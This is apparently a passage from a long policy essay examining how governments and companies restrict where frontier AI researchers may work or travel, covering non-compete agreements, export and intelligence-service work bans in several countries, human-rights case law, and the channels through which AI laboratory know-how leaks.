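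The reply is most persuasive about experiments, because whoever starts a dangerous training run creates the risk directly. Someone who publishes a method creates a risk only if others use it, and they would need chips and money, which a government can control in less intrusive ways. But publication is harder to reverse, because nobody can withdraw an idea once it has spread, while a laboratory can sometimes stop an experiment. The reply gives least support to keeping people out of the field. A student who applies for a machine learning course has not endangered anyone, and the state would be restricting her for what she might do years later.

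## Restricting the next job: non-compete agreements

A government that found exit bans and research bans too drastic could leave the problem to AI companies, which can write non-compete agreements into their employment contracts. A researcher who resigned would then have to wait some months before joining a rival laboratory. In the meantime she could travel, live abroad or work in another field.

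Making a researcher wait a few months before starting a new job is less intrusive than an exit ban, so under the proportionality test a government that imposed a ban would have to explain why a wait was not enough.

The argument for a non-compete is stronger if the company pays the researcher while she waits. A company that must pay a year's salary for no work has a reason to restrict only researchers whose know-how is worth more than that. An exit ban costs a government very little per person, so officials have no similar reason to limit how many people they ban.

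### How a non-compete agreement works

Suppose the researcher's contract bars her from working for a competitor for six months after she leaves. If she resigns and accepts a rival's offer, her old employer can ask a court for an injunction that stops her from starting until the six months are over. An English court will enforce the clause only if it protects a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and goes no further than reasonably necessary.

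An unenforceable non-compete clause can still keep someone out of a job, because many people never test theirs in court. Crossland Solicitors' *Reforming non-compete clauses* (2026) notes the British government's concern that workers often spend six to twelve months out of their field because they cannot afford to challenge the clause.

A secrecy clause, or confidentiality agreement, is milder than a non-compete because it lets the researcher start her new job at once and forbids her only to use or reveal her old employer's secrets. It is also harder to enforce, since her old employer cannot hear what she says in meetings at the new one. It works poorly for tacit knowledge, because a judge would struggle to separate a company's secrets from a researcher's general skill. A non-compete avoids that difficulty by keeping her out of the rival's laboratory, but it also stops her from doing work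 there that would have used no secrets.

An employer that puts a departing researcher on garden leave, the British term for paid notice, tells her to stay at home for a long notice period. She remains an employee on full pay and cannot start another job until the period ends. A non-compete normally begins after employment ends, and whether she is paid during it depends on her contract and her country. France, Germany and Italy require employers to pay compensation for as long as a non-compete lasts, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Non-compete reform back on the table*.

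### Google DeepMind's year of paid leave

In 2025 Business Insider reported that some staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had non-competes in Britain of up to twelve months. The report, which Slashdot's *Google DeepMind Has a Weapon in the AI Talent Wars* quotes, relied on four anonymous former employees. Other accounts, including heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*, mostly repeat it, so they add little independent evidence.

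The clauses reportedly applied especially to people on important projects such as Gemini, Google's main AI model, and only some senior researchers had to wait a full year. One former employee asked who would want to hire someone who could not start for a year, adding, "That's forever in AI" (TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*). Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director, had already publicly criticised the practice.

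A one-year non-compete probably protects a good deal of know-how, because training methods change so fast that some of those a researcher remembered would be out of date by the time she started her next job. The rapid change also harms her, because she falls behind during that year.

A non-compete protects the company, and any benefit to the public is incidental. DeepMind could let a researcher join a careless laboratory that it did not see as a competitive threat. It could also hold back a researcher who was leaving because she thought DeepMind itself was careless and wanted to work somewhere safer. She is less free to withdraw from a project for reasons of conscience if she must then spend a year away from her field.

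### What the right to work requires

*General Comment No. 18* (2006), by the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, is the fullest interpretation of Article 6 of the ICESCR. The Committee reads the article as including a right not to be unfairly deprived of work, but not an absolute right to obtain a job. The comment never mentions non-competes, so any conclusion about them is an inference.

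A researcher could not rely on the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights directly against DeepMind, but the UN committee that monitors it says states must protect people's right to work from interference by others. The committee lists failing to regulate companies that infringe this right as an example of a violation. A government that let employers impose non-competes of any length on anyone could plausibly be in breach, though the committee does not specify a maximum length.

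A paper published by the United Nations (2003), two years before the Committee adopted the comment, went further, arguing that "nobody may be hindered to do work that is freely chosen or accepted". Taken literally, this would rule out almost every non-compete that a court enforces. But Article 4 of the treaty allows some limits, and the researcher also freely chose her first job and its terms. Her consent deserves more weight the stronger her bargaining position was. The European Court of Human Rights gave little weight to the standard contracts that Russian officers signed, but an AI researcher with several offers can negotiate.

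Paying a researcher during the restriction meets only part of the objection. Full pay on garden leave secures her living but leaves her without work or a free choice of it, and the Committee stresses that work matters for personal development and recognition in the community. An unpaid non-compete may leave her with neither income nor work.

The Committee also applies a strong presumption against measures that take away existing protection, including measures that deny particular groups access to employment. The state has to prove it considered all the alternatives first. If Britain banned non-competes and later exempted AI laboratories for security reasons, it would probably have to prove this. It would face a more direct challenge if it barred researchers from the job itself, as some states do with former officials.

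### American and British law

In the United States, California, Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma ban nearly all non-competes, according to the National Law Review (2026), and Washington State will do the same from 30 June 2027. Washington already bans them for employees who earn less than about $127,000 a year, so the new law will mainly help better-paid people, who presumably include most AI researchers at Microsoft and Amazon near Seattle. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Washington Bans Nearly All Noncompete Agreements* (2026) warns employers of a greater risk of intellectual property theft and advises them to strengthen their confidentiality agreements.

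California's ban matters most for frontier AI because OpenAI, Anthropic and several other developers have their headquarters there. Dom Hallas, who runs a British lobby group for start-ups, said that Silicon Valley "was built on free-flowing talent" (Tech.eu's *UK to ban non-compete clauses, marking boon for startups and scaleups* (2026)). The ban may have helped Silicon Valley succeed, but the region also had strong universities and plenty of investors, so its success alone does not show how much the ban contributed.

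The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition and consumer protection agency, tried to ban non-competes nationally. Its rule of May 2024 would have prohibited new non-competes from 4 September and made existing ones unenforceable except for senior executives. The agency estimated that about 30 million people, one in five American workers, had such agreements. A federal court in Texas set the rule aside before it took effect, ruling that it exceeded the agency's powers and was arbitrary. The FTC voted 3–1 to drop its appeals on 5 September 2025 and removed the rule from the federal code in February 2026, as its *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026) records.

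The FTC's chairman thought the rule was plainly illegal, but in the *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) he agreed that some employers abuse non-competes so badly that workers struggle to make a living. He preferred to bring cases against individual companies, and the day before his statement the agency had acted against a pet cremation business. He wanted Congress and the states to make any general rules.

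Britain still allows non-competes, though its government plans to restrict them. After a call for evidence in 2016, an earlier government concluded that non-competes were "a valuable and necessary tool" for employers (CMS's *UK Government re-opens the potential for legislating on employee non-compete clauses*). On 9 October 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called them "a drag on innovation" and promised legislation. He said people were often "held back and unpaid" while they waited for a non-compete to expire (LBC's *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law*).

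The effect on AI researchers will depend on which option the government chooses. In November 2025 it asked for views on a complete ban, a time limit, a time limit that varied with company size, a ban below a salary threshold, and a ban below a threshold combined with a three-month limit for people who earn more. A ban below a salary threshold would not help a highly paid researcher at DeepMind, while a three-month limit would cut the longest reported wait from twelve months to three. DeepMind might then lengthen its notice periods. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *PM Announces Plans To Restrict The Use Of Non-competes* (2026) suggests that the government might limit those as well. It also reports that Australia is proposing a ban only for people below a high-income threshold.

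In the Budget of 28 October, the government said the reform would apply across the whole economy, but did not choose between a ban, a time limit and a salary threshold or say whether employers would have to pay (A&O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026)). It promised a detailed position in early 2027 and said it wanted to protect intellectual property as well as economic dynamism, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *No Further Details Of Non-compete Reform Proposals Included In Budget* (2026).

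Many established employers dislike the plans. TheCityUK, the financial industry's lobby group, supports the government's aims but fears that the reforms would undermine them (*Our response to the Department for Business and Trade (DBT) working paper* (2026)). The law firm Mishcon de Reya surveyed its employer clients and found that they most often wanted no change. Their favourite among the government's options was a time limit, preferably of six or twelve months (*The Government Renews Its Pledge To Restrict Non-compete Clauses* (2026)).

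The UK government presented its reform of non-compete agreements as part of its plan for economic growth, and AI start-ups such as ElevenLabs and Synthesia campaigned for it. None of the four objectives that Crossland Solicitors list for the reform concerns national security. Britain is preparing to make it easier for AI researchers to change jobs, which some proposals for preventing dangerous AI would make harder.

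### xAI's lawsuit against a former engineer

Even where non-competes are void, a court can briefly keep a researcher out of a job if there is evidence that he took secrets. On 28 August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, who had joined in February 2024 as one of about 20 early engineers and had resigned to work for OpenAI. The complaint alleged that he had uploaded confidential data to his personal storage on 25 July, three days before he resigned (PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*).

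Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a temporary restraining order on 2 September. Li's lawyer accepted that there would be an order but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) rested on a confidentiality agreement that Li had signed, not on a non-compete. It gave him three business days to return xAI's confidential information and to hand over his devices and online accounts for up to 14 days so that specialists could find and delete any that remained. It also barred him from any role involving generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed that all of its information was gone. Until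 then, he could not discuss generative AI with a competitor's employees, suppliers or customers, and "customers", read literally, would include anyone who pays for ChatGPT.

For a few weeks, then, a secrecy clause had much the same effect as a non-compete in a state that bans nearly all such agreements. The order had safeguards that an ordinary non-compete lacks. A judge had looked at evidence about Li, the job ban depended on the deletion of particular files, and the order would expire after five weeks unless the court or the parties extended it. Its weakness was that xAI, Li's opponent in the case and OpenAI's competitor, would decide when the deletion was complete.

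An order like this would be hard to get against a researcher who had copied nothing. A court can have files deleted but not memories, so a job ban that lasted until the secrets were gone would never end. xAI also sued OpenAI itself for hiring its staff and allegedly encouraging them to take secrets. Judge Lin dismissed that case in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend its claim. She wrote that xAI had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI, only to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026)).

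### What happened when states changed their laws

Michigan refused to enforce non-competes from 1905 until 1985, when it passed an antitrust law that repealed the ban, apparently by accident. Because nobody seems to have planned the change, it was unlikely to be a response to something inventors were already doing. This gave economists an unusually good way to test whether non-competes keep people in their jobs.

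*Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patents to trace when inventors changed employers. It compared inventors in Michigan, which began enforcing non-competes in 1985, with inventors in states that still did not enforce them, before and after the change. Mobility in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to the other states. The fall was larger among inventors who worked in narrow technical fields or whose skills were specific to one company.

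An average fall of 8% means that most moves still happened. The effect on people who had signed a non-compete was probably larger, since the study also counted inventors who had not. Frontier AI researchers might react more strongly than the average inventor if their skills are similarly specialised. However, patents record only some job changes, and the car industry dominated Michigan's economy, although the study controlled for changes in that industry.

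*Regional Disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) studied the same change in the law and found that it drove inventors from Michigan to states that did not enforce non-competes. The effect was stronger among inventors who collaborated more and whose work had more influence, the people a government worried about losing know-how would most want to keep.

Hawaii made the opposite change in 2015, when it banned non-competes for technology workers. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian et al., 2022) found that the ban increased these workers' mobility by 11% and the pay of new hires by 4%. The rise in pay suggests that non-competes had lowered pay even for workers who did not want to leave, because an employee who cannot go to a competitor has less power to negotiate a raise. Hawaii's labour market is small and remote, so the figures may not apply to San Francisco or London.

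### If one country restricts researchers and another does not

The Michigan findings suggest that if only one country enforced strict non-competes, it would keep more researchers in their current jobs but lose some of the best ones abroad. A researcher at DeepMind in London, for example, could look for a job in California. A British court might order her not to take it, but DeepMind would probably struggle to enforce that order in California, which treats non-competes as void.

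The pull of places that don't enforce non-competes should be weaker between countries than between American states, because a researcher in London would need a visa to move to San Francisco and an inventor in Detroit would not. Paying people during the restriction may also reduce the effect. The American studies contain little evidence on clauses that pay a full salary for the whole period, but a researcher may well prefer a paid year in London to a hurried emigration. However, a graduate with offers from both London and San Francisco could avoid the restriction entirely by choosing San Francisco from the start.

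For a government worried about a hostile state, the bigger problem is that non-competes are better at stopping moves to domestic competitors than moves to a rival country. A researcher who wants to join another company in London has to obey the British courts if she wants to keep living and working there. She has much less to fear if she plans to settle permanently in a rival country whose courts would ignore a British order. A ban on joining competitors at home could even make the foreign offer more attractive, since it might be the only job in her field that she could start immediately.

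Supporters of exit bans could argue against relying on contracts, because a contract is hardest to enforce once the researcher has left the country. But an exit ban would give researchers a stronger reason to leave before it applied to them. Foreign researchers deciding where to work would have to consider that they might not be able to go home.

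## Cooling-off periods and permits for foreign work in democracies

Courts in a rival country can ignore a non-compete agreement, and a company cannot send anyone to prison for breaking one. Several democracies have therefore used criminal law, permits or heavy fines to control what people with sensitive skills do for other countries. Most of these rules restrict the person's work but not their travel.

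### Former American intelligence staff

The Federation of American Scientists' *Former Intelligence Employees Must Report Foreign Jobs* explains that, for up to two years after leaving, American intelligence staff with access to the most sensitive information once only had to report any job with a foreign government. Congress added bans on such work in 2022, six months after three former American intelligence and military operatives agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve criminal charges over hacking work for the United Arab Emirates.

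Section 3073a of title 50 of the U.S. Code sets out the bans. The head of each intelligence agency decides which posts they cover, based on how much access a post gives to sensitive sources, methods or similar secrets. For 30 months after leaving such a post, a person may not work for or advise a foreign government, or a company that it controls or mostly finances, on national security, intelligence, military matters or internal security. For China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and Syria, the ban lasts for life.

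The ban depends on the subject of the work as well as the employer, so a former analyst could teach French literature at a Chinese state university the week after she resigned, but could not help the university with a military project. She could go to prison for up to five years if she broke the rule knowingly and wilfully.

The former analyst can ask her old agency for a waiver of up to five years, which its head may grant only after finding that the job will not harm national security. The waiver pauses the 30-month ban, and the remaining months apply once it ends. The section provides no appeal if the agency refuses. Agency heads must tell congressional committees about every waiver they grant or revoke, which lets legislators notice favouritism. She must also report any covered job to the agency each year, with no end date.

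Congress gave staff a chance to avoid the lifetime ban by telling agencies to warn them before and during a covered posting and to explain how they could opt out of such posts. The ban applies only to people who held a covered post after the agencies issued new regulations.

This law does not cover most AI researchers, but it defines employees to include an intelligence agency's contractors. If a frontier laboratory did classified work for such an agency, the agency's head could designate some of the laboratory's posts, and the researchers in those posts would face the same bans.

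### Australia's permits for foreign work

Thomson Geer's *Legislative update strengthening Australia's defence framework* describes reports in late 2022 that former members of Australia's armed forces might have been approached to train China's military. The Parliament of Australia responded with the *Defence Amendment (Safeguarding Australia’s Military Secrets) Act 2024* (2024), which created a foreign-work permit. According to *Safeguarding Australia’s Military Secrets legislation* by West (2024), the defence department's security chief, the scheme began on 6 May 2024 and the offences took effect on 7 August.

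Anyone who has left the armed forces, the defence department or the submarine agency needs a permit to work for a foreign military or government body, even in a job unrelated to defence, unless the minister has exempted them. Working without a permit carries a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison, four times the American maximum. "Government body" includes a company that a foreign state controls and grants special legal rights or privileges. The law would therefore cover a job at a state-controlled AI company of this kind, but not one at an independent private laboratory unless the work was on a foreign government's behalf.

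The minister narrows this very broad rule by exempting groups of people and countries. Former staff become exempt after one, five or ten years, depending on their previous work, according to an explanatory statement by the Australian Department of Defence (2024). The City of Unley's *Protect Australia's Military Secrets* notes that certain work with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand may need no permit. Australian law covers every foreign country by default and lets the minister exempt safe ones, whereas American law names the countries it treats as most dangerous.

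The time limits therefore depend on the minister. In August 2024, about three months after the scheme began, the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence (Non-foreign work restricted individual) Amendment Determination 2024* (2024) raised one of them from five years to ten. The main list of exemptions, the Department of Defence's *Defence (Non-foreign work restricted individual) Determination 2024* (2024), is due to lapse in October 2034. If it lapsed without a replacement, the Act would restrict all former defence staff for life.

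An applicant gets a more individual assessment than the men in the Russian state-secrets cases did. The minister must consider what work she did, how long she served, what information she saw and what the new job involves. Before refusing, the minister must tell her and give her at least 14 days to reply. If an official made the decision, she can ask for an internal review and then go to an independent tribunal. If the review produces no answer within 90 days, that counts as a refusal. If the minister decided personally, she can go straight to the tribunal.

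Australia's permit terms would make it hard to plan a career abroad. The minister may omit reasons from the notice if disclosing them would harm security, but the notice must state that reasons have been omitted. The minister can also cancel a permit on security grounds without hearing from the holder beforehand. A permit lasts at most three years, and the Australian Department of Defence warns that a previous approval does not guarantee the next one.

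The Act applies to people who left defence work before Parliament passed it, so some of them could not have considered the restriction when they took the job. An independent review must start after five years. The Australian Department of Defence has also been asking for comments on changes to the exemptions, as its *SAMS consultation paper* explains.

Under one part of the Act, citizens and permanent residents who have never worked in defence need a permit to train a foreign military or government body in military tactics, or in technology on the munitions part of Australia's export control list. A civilian AI researcher would probably need a permit to teach a foreign army to select targets with machine learning, but probably not to teach a general machine learning course at a foreign state university.

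### South Korea's designated experts

South Korea's controls rely on non-compete agreements. Under a law on strategic industries that took effect in August 2022, a company with a designated technology, such as advanced memory chips, can ask the government to designate key engineers as experts. The company can then sign contracts with them that limit moves to foreign competitors for a set period and require them to report their next job. If the company fears a leak, it can ask the government for an expert's entry and exit records.

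The Korean state reserves its harshest penalty for leaks. An engineer who takes a designated technology abroad for use there can go to prison for at least five years. The state leaves limits on changing employers to contracts. An engineer who breaks the job clause faces a civil case, and a court can refuse to enforce the clause if it is unreasonable.

Korean courts also enforce ordinary non-competes in this industry. In early 2024 a court in Seoul ordered a former SK hynix engineer to stop working for Micron, an American chipmaker, or pay 10 million won (about $7,500) for each day he disobeyed. He had signed a two-year non-compete when he left in July 2022, so less than five months of it remained. The United States is South Korea's closest ally, so the case suggests that such controls protect a company's market position at least as much as national security.

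### American engineers and Chinese chips

In October 2022 the United States restricted some work by people who had never held a government post. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule issued by the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, required "US persons" to get a licence before supporting the development or production of certain advanced chips in China. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, refugees and anyone in the United States, as well as American companies.

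Companies responded immediately. ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, and American suppliers withdrew engineers from Chinese factories. Some senior managers of Chinese chip companies were American citizens and had to consider whether they could keep both their jobs and their citizenship.

The eCFR's current *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* covers people who authorise shipments of certain items to advanced chip plants, deliver the items or service them. This is narrower than the phrase "supporting chip development" suggests. The rule applies to plants owned by companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Clerical work, published information and the results of fundamental research are exempt. An engineer who wrote an academic paper on chip design would not need a licence,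 even if a Chinese company used the paper.

Since 2023 the rule has also exempted people who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries. Mondaq quotes the bureau as not wanting to unduly undermine Americans' ability to hold such jobs. An American engineer may therefore service a machine for a Dutch company without a licence but need one to do the same work for a Chinese company. This makes sense if the government trusts the Dutch company to obey the export controls that apply to it, but it makes the engineer's employer matter more than the risk of the task.

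The bureau normally refuses licences for this work in China. A deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison under the export control statute. An applicant can appeal within the Commerce Department, but Congress has exempted export licensing from the usual court review of agency decisions. The restriction has no end date and applies even to engineers who have never handled a secret.

The same regulation also bars US persons from taking a job without a licence if they know it may help the intelligence arm of China's armed forces. An American who trained models for such a unit without a licence would break this rule, whatever the models were for and wherever she lived. The bureau can also notify a named person that they need a licence for an activity because it could support one of the listed weapons or military-intelligence uses. It could send an AI researcher such a notice without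 a new law from Congress, although a job at an ordinary Chinese AI company would be hard to fit into those categories.

### Taiwan's approval for trips to China

Since 28 April 2023, Taiwan has required people who work on state-funded core technologies to get government permission before travelling to China or changing planes there (Taipei Times, 2023). Those who go without permission face a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million, or up to about US$325,000, according to Taiwan News (2023).

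The rule applies to private companies and universities as well as government laboratories. Under Taiwan's *政府機關(構)委託補助出資國家核心關鍵技術計畫認定辦法*, it covers a project if the work concerns a technology on the cabinet's published list and the state pays more than half the cost. A panel of at least five experts and officials examines each project and invites its leader to explain the work. The organisation doing the research then names the people who know the technical secrets, and the funding body must tell them and the immigration agency that they have been named.

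The version of *臺灣地區與大陸地區人民關係條例* in Taiwan's Laws and Regulations Database applies the requirement for three years after a person leaves or the funding ends. A committee from the interior and justice ministries, the security bureau and the council for relations with China decides on each trip. Under a guide to the procedure, *從事涉及國家核心關鍵技術人員赴陸納管及造冊通知作業*, applicants are to submit an itinerary seven working days ahead, except in emergencies. The reasons it accepts from current staff include visiting a sick relative and work-related exchanges. Anyone who is refused can use Taiwan's ordinary administrative appeals and courts.

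At least one university has a standard form for this. National Taiwan Ocean University's *涉及國家核心關鍵技術業務人員（含離職或受委託、補助、出資終止人員）進入大陸地區申請表* requires the traveller to state where she will stay, whom she will visit and her telephone number in China. The body that funds her research then marks whether it agrees. These demands resemble some of the obstacles to travel that the UN Human Rights Committee has criticised. Taiwan is not a UN member, but it gave the ICCPR the force of domestic law in 2009, so a researcher could raise this objection in its courts.

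She could also question the law's aim. The law firm Lee and Li's *Amendments to the National Security Act and the Act Governing Relations* describes the 2022 changes as protecting the competitiveness of high-tech industry and national economic interests. Article 12(3) of the ICCPR does not allow a state to restrict travel for economic reasons. The government would answer that its chip industry is a matter of national security, because China claims Taiwan and threatens to take it by force. That argument is stronger in Taiwan than it would be almost anywhere else, but it does not address the objection that defeated Russia's travel bans at the European Court of Human Rights.

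Taiwan requires exit permits for staff at the National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology, its state weapons developer. Since 2021 the institute's statute has required staff to get its approval before going abroad, according to the Ministry of National Defense's *國家中山科學研究院人員申請出國出境辦法草案*. Draft rules for applying the statute would cover about 10,000 people, including consultants and directors, and would bar trips to China, Hong Kong and Macau without a special permit, the Taipei Times (2021) reported. Many of these people are civilian scientists and engineers. Taiwan is an established democracy that has required exit permits for a large technical workforce, although only at one state employer and not across an industry.

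Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense also restricts travel to China by former staff. Its *從事國防事務現職及退離職人員申請進入大陸地區作業規定* (2020) sets the restriction at three, four or five years, depending on how secret their work was. Officials can normally extend it once, by up to three years. Unlike Vanunu, former staff can usually work out the latest date their restriction could end.

### Britain's orders against named people

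Britain has no general permit for foreign work, but under Part 2 of the National Security Act 2023 the home secretary can restrict an individual by order. The order can set where the person lives, forbid them to leave the country, and limit their contacts, work and studies. Breaking it without a reasonable excuse is a crime punishable by several years in prison.

The home secretary must reasonably believe that the person is or has been involved in threats on behalf of a foreign power, such as espionage, and that the conditions are necessary to protect the country. Except in urgent cases, the High Court must give permission first, and it then reviews the order at a full hearing. An order lasts one year, and the home secretary can renew it for up to five years in total. The government can present secret evidence in the person's absence. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate, which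 Vanunu did not have, can challenge that evidence but usually cannot discuss it with the person after seeing it.

Britain modelled these orders on its measures against suspected terrorists, which have rarely applied to more than about ten people at once. This suggests that the orders are also meant for exceptional cases.

A researcher who only accepted a job in Shenzhen would not meet the threshold. But the Act also makes it a crime to obtain or disclose a trade secret for a foreign power. If officials had evidence that she had agreed to bring her employer's methods with her, Britain could lawfully forbid her to leave before any trial. She could not rely on Protocol 4, which Britain has not ratified, but she could argue that the order interfered disproportionately with her private life.

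### What a person can sign away

Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968 and promised in writing never to publish anything about the agency without its approval. In 1977 he published *Decent Interval*, a book about the agency's work in South Vietnam, without asking. The government sued him but accepted, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information.

In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the US Supreme Court nevertheless ruled six to three that all of Snepp's profits belonged to the government. The majority stressed that he had signed the agreement voluntarily and held a position of trust. It reasoned that an author may not recognise which information is harmful, and that foreign sources will stop helping an agency that cannot control what its officers publish. It added in a footnote that the CIA could have imposed reasonable restrictions even without an express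 agreement.

Justice Stevens, dissenting, compared Snepp's promise to a non-compete agreement. He thought the government had no legitimate interest to protect when a book contained no secrets. His comparison exposes a weakness in the majority's reasoning, because consent to a restriction does not show that the restriction is reasonable.

*Snepp* gives only limited support for a job ban. Snepp had to submit his writing for review, but he could work for anyone he liked. The court never considered whether a former officer could be bound by a promise not to work in an entire field. An AI researcher at a private company also doesn't owe the government the duty of trust that Snepp owed the CIA, unless she has signed a secrecy agreement with the government in return for a security clearance.

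### When a job ban is too broad

Juozas Sidabras and Kęstutis Džiautas both worked for the KGB, the Soviet security service, in Lithuania. After the country became independent, Sidabras became a tax inspector and Džiautas a prosecutor. A law that took effect in 1999 forced them out of these posts and barred them for ten years from many private jobs, including work in banks, law, telecommunications, private security and schools.

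In *Sidabras and Džiautas v. Lithuania* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights ruled five to two that the private-sector ban was discriminatory. The European Convention contains no right to choose one's profession, so the Court relied on the men's right to private life and the Convention's prohibition of discrimination. It reasoned that the law had cut them off from much of ordinary working life and left them with a lasting stigma.

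The judges accepted that a state may demand loyalty from its own officials, but did not think it could demand the same from employees of private companies. The law did not define the forbidden jobs precisely or connect them to the danger that former KGB officers were supposed to pose. The ban also began 13 years after Sidabras had left the KGB and nine years after Džiautas had, so any threat they posed had probably faded.

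The two men had not agreed to these restrictions, since the law did not exist when they joined the KGB, whereas Snepp knew the terms before he started. But the European Court of Human Rights has since given little weight to consent in the Russian cases. European judges would therefore probably pay more attention to how closely a forbidden job relates to the risk, whatever the researcher had signed, while American judges would be more likely to start with the contract.

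The American intelligence law does fairly well by both standards. It gives people advance notice and bans only security-related work for foreign governments. Australia's Act does worse on consent because it applies to people who had already left. It also covers government jobs with no connection to defence unless an exemption applies. The chip rule applies without anyone's consent, but it defines the forbidden tasks more precisely than either law.

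A law that forbade former frontier AI researchers to take any technology job abroad would repeat Lithuania's mistake. A ban on helping a hostile state's military laboratory train its largest models would address the danger much more directly. It would still have to be no stricter than the risk justified, and last no longer than the researchers' know-how mattered.

### How close these controls come to civilian researchers

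The six regimes have similar parts, but only Britain's orders require a court's permission in advance.

| Regime | Destination | Time limit | Maximum penalty | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence staff | Foreign governments; six countries for life | 30 months or none | 5 years in prison | No appeal in the statute |
| Australia | Foreign governments, except exempt countries | 1, 5 or 10 years by role | 20 years in prison | Independent tribunal |
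| South Korea | Foreign competitors | Set by contract | Civil remedies for changing jobs | Courts |
| US chip rule | Chip plants tied to China and other embargoed states | None | 20 years in prison | Mainly within the department |
| Taiwan's core technologies | China | 3 years after leaving | Fine of NT$10 million | Administrative appeals and courts |
| Britain | Set by each order | 5 years in total | Prison | High Court |

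The lifetime ban on work for six governments is easier to defend than Vanunu's confinement, because it leaves a former officer free to live and work almost anywhere. The chip rule is more troubling because it has no time limit, has little independent review, and applies to people who never chose secret work. It remains proportionate mainly because it covers a narrow list of tasks, which the Commerce Department can change by regulation.

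Taiwan's core-technology rule comes closest to controlling civilian researchers as a group. It covers engineers in private companies, restricts their holiday travel as well as their work, and still applies after they leave their jobs. But it applies only to state-funded work, so it would miss most researchers at frontier AI companies. It also restricts travel only to mainland China, so an engineer it covers can fly to San Francisco and work for an American competitor without needing approval under this rule.

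The American chip rule does not depend on state funding or a former government post, so it is easier to apply to private AI laboratories than rules that do. A government could forbid its citizens to help train the largest models for listed foreign organisations, while leaving them free to travel, publish and work for anyone else. The rule would still apply to them abroad, but the government could punish them only if they returned or another country handed them over.

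Taiwan's cabinet has proposed adding politicians to its list of people who need permission to visit China. The draft it approved in December 2025 would require legislators to get permission from a joint committee, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. Officials answerable to the government would decide whether opposition legislators could go.

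## Whether restricting people keeps know-how in

A government that restricts where people travel or work to keep know-how in assumes that the restrictions will stop their knowledge from leaving. Russia could not show the European Court of Human Rights that its travel bans did this, so the bans failed the proportionality test. Whether similar restrictions would work on AI researchers therefore affects whether they would be lawful.

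### How know-how leaves a laboratory

The RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, has listed 44 ways outsiders could obtain an AI laboratory's methods, including bribery, wiretaps and stolen passwords (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*). Twenty experts in AI and security rated how feasible each one would be for five classes of attacker, so the ratings are informed judgements rather than counts of actual leaks.

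The table groups the main channels and asks which of them a restriction on a researcher would close.

| Channel | Exit ban | Limit on foreign work |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher joins a rival abroad | Closes it, unless she can do the job from home | Closes it while the state can enforce the limit |
| Conversation | Stops only meetings abroad | Stops only advice given as part of a job |
| Publication | No effect | No effect |
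| Theft of files | Little effect | Little effect |
| Hacking | No effect | No effect |
| Copying a model's outputs | No effect | No effect |

The last channel is distillation, in which a rival puts many questions to the laboratory's model and trains its own model on the answers, without any contact with the laboratory's staff.

The experts worried most about people, especially employees who let something slip at a conference or a party. They thought even the weakest attacker, a single person with a few days and $1,000, could feasibly get information from former employees. This supports some control on people, but much of the talking happens within the home country. Even Aschenbrenner, who wanted to reduce researchers' freedom to leave, wrote in *Situational Awareness* that a spy could "just go to any SF party or look through the office windows".

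Buck and Anders of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, write in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that Buck often hears gossip about one AI company from friends at another, and that researchers occasionally tell him things that seem to be important secrets. Top researchers also move between companies so often that Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) compares frontier AI to a single, tightly connected ecosystem. An exit ban would not affect these domestic contacts, and a rival might need only one good source among them.

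Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include limits on researchers' travel only at the two highest of their five security levels, which are meant to stop the intelligence services of leading states. At those levels, they combine travel limits with limits on communication, government-style vetting and isolated facilities. This fits the European Court's observation in *Bartik* that the Soviet travel ban had worked only alongside censorship.

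At the lower levels, a company would classify its data, watch for disloyal insiders and divide up its work so fewer people knew a whole method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think laboratories could probably start on this now. A government that had not yet required these steps would struggle to convince a court that an exit ban was the least intrusive measure that would work.

### What fits in a message and what needs a person

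A very valuable method can be very small. Participants in the RAND workshop thought an overheard phone call could have leaked the central idea of the transformer. The European Court objected that the Russian applicants could pass on their secrets without going abroad or meeting anyone, and that reasoning fully applies to an idea like this. It also applies to long and complicated files, because an employee could upload tens of thousands of lines of training code in minutes, even though nobody could memorise them.

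Tacit knowledge is harder to send. Suppose a training run goes well for three weeks and then suddenly gets worse. An engineer who has seen this before may look at the graphs and suspect a batch of bad data or a faulty chip. She could not have put that advice in a letter beforehand, because it depends on the details of that run. She would be most useful to a rival if she worked beside its engineers every day.

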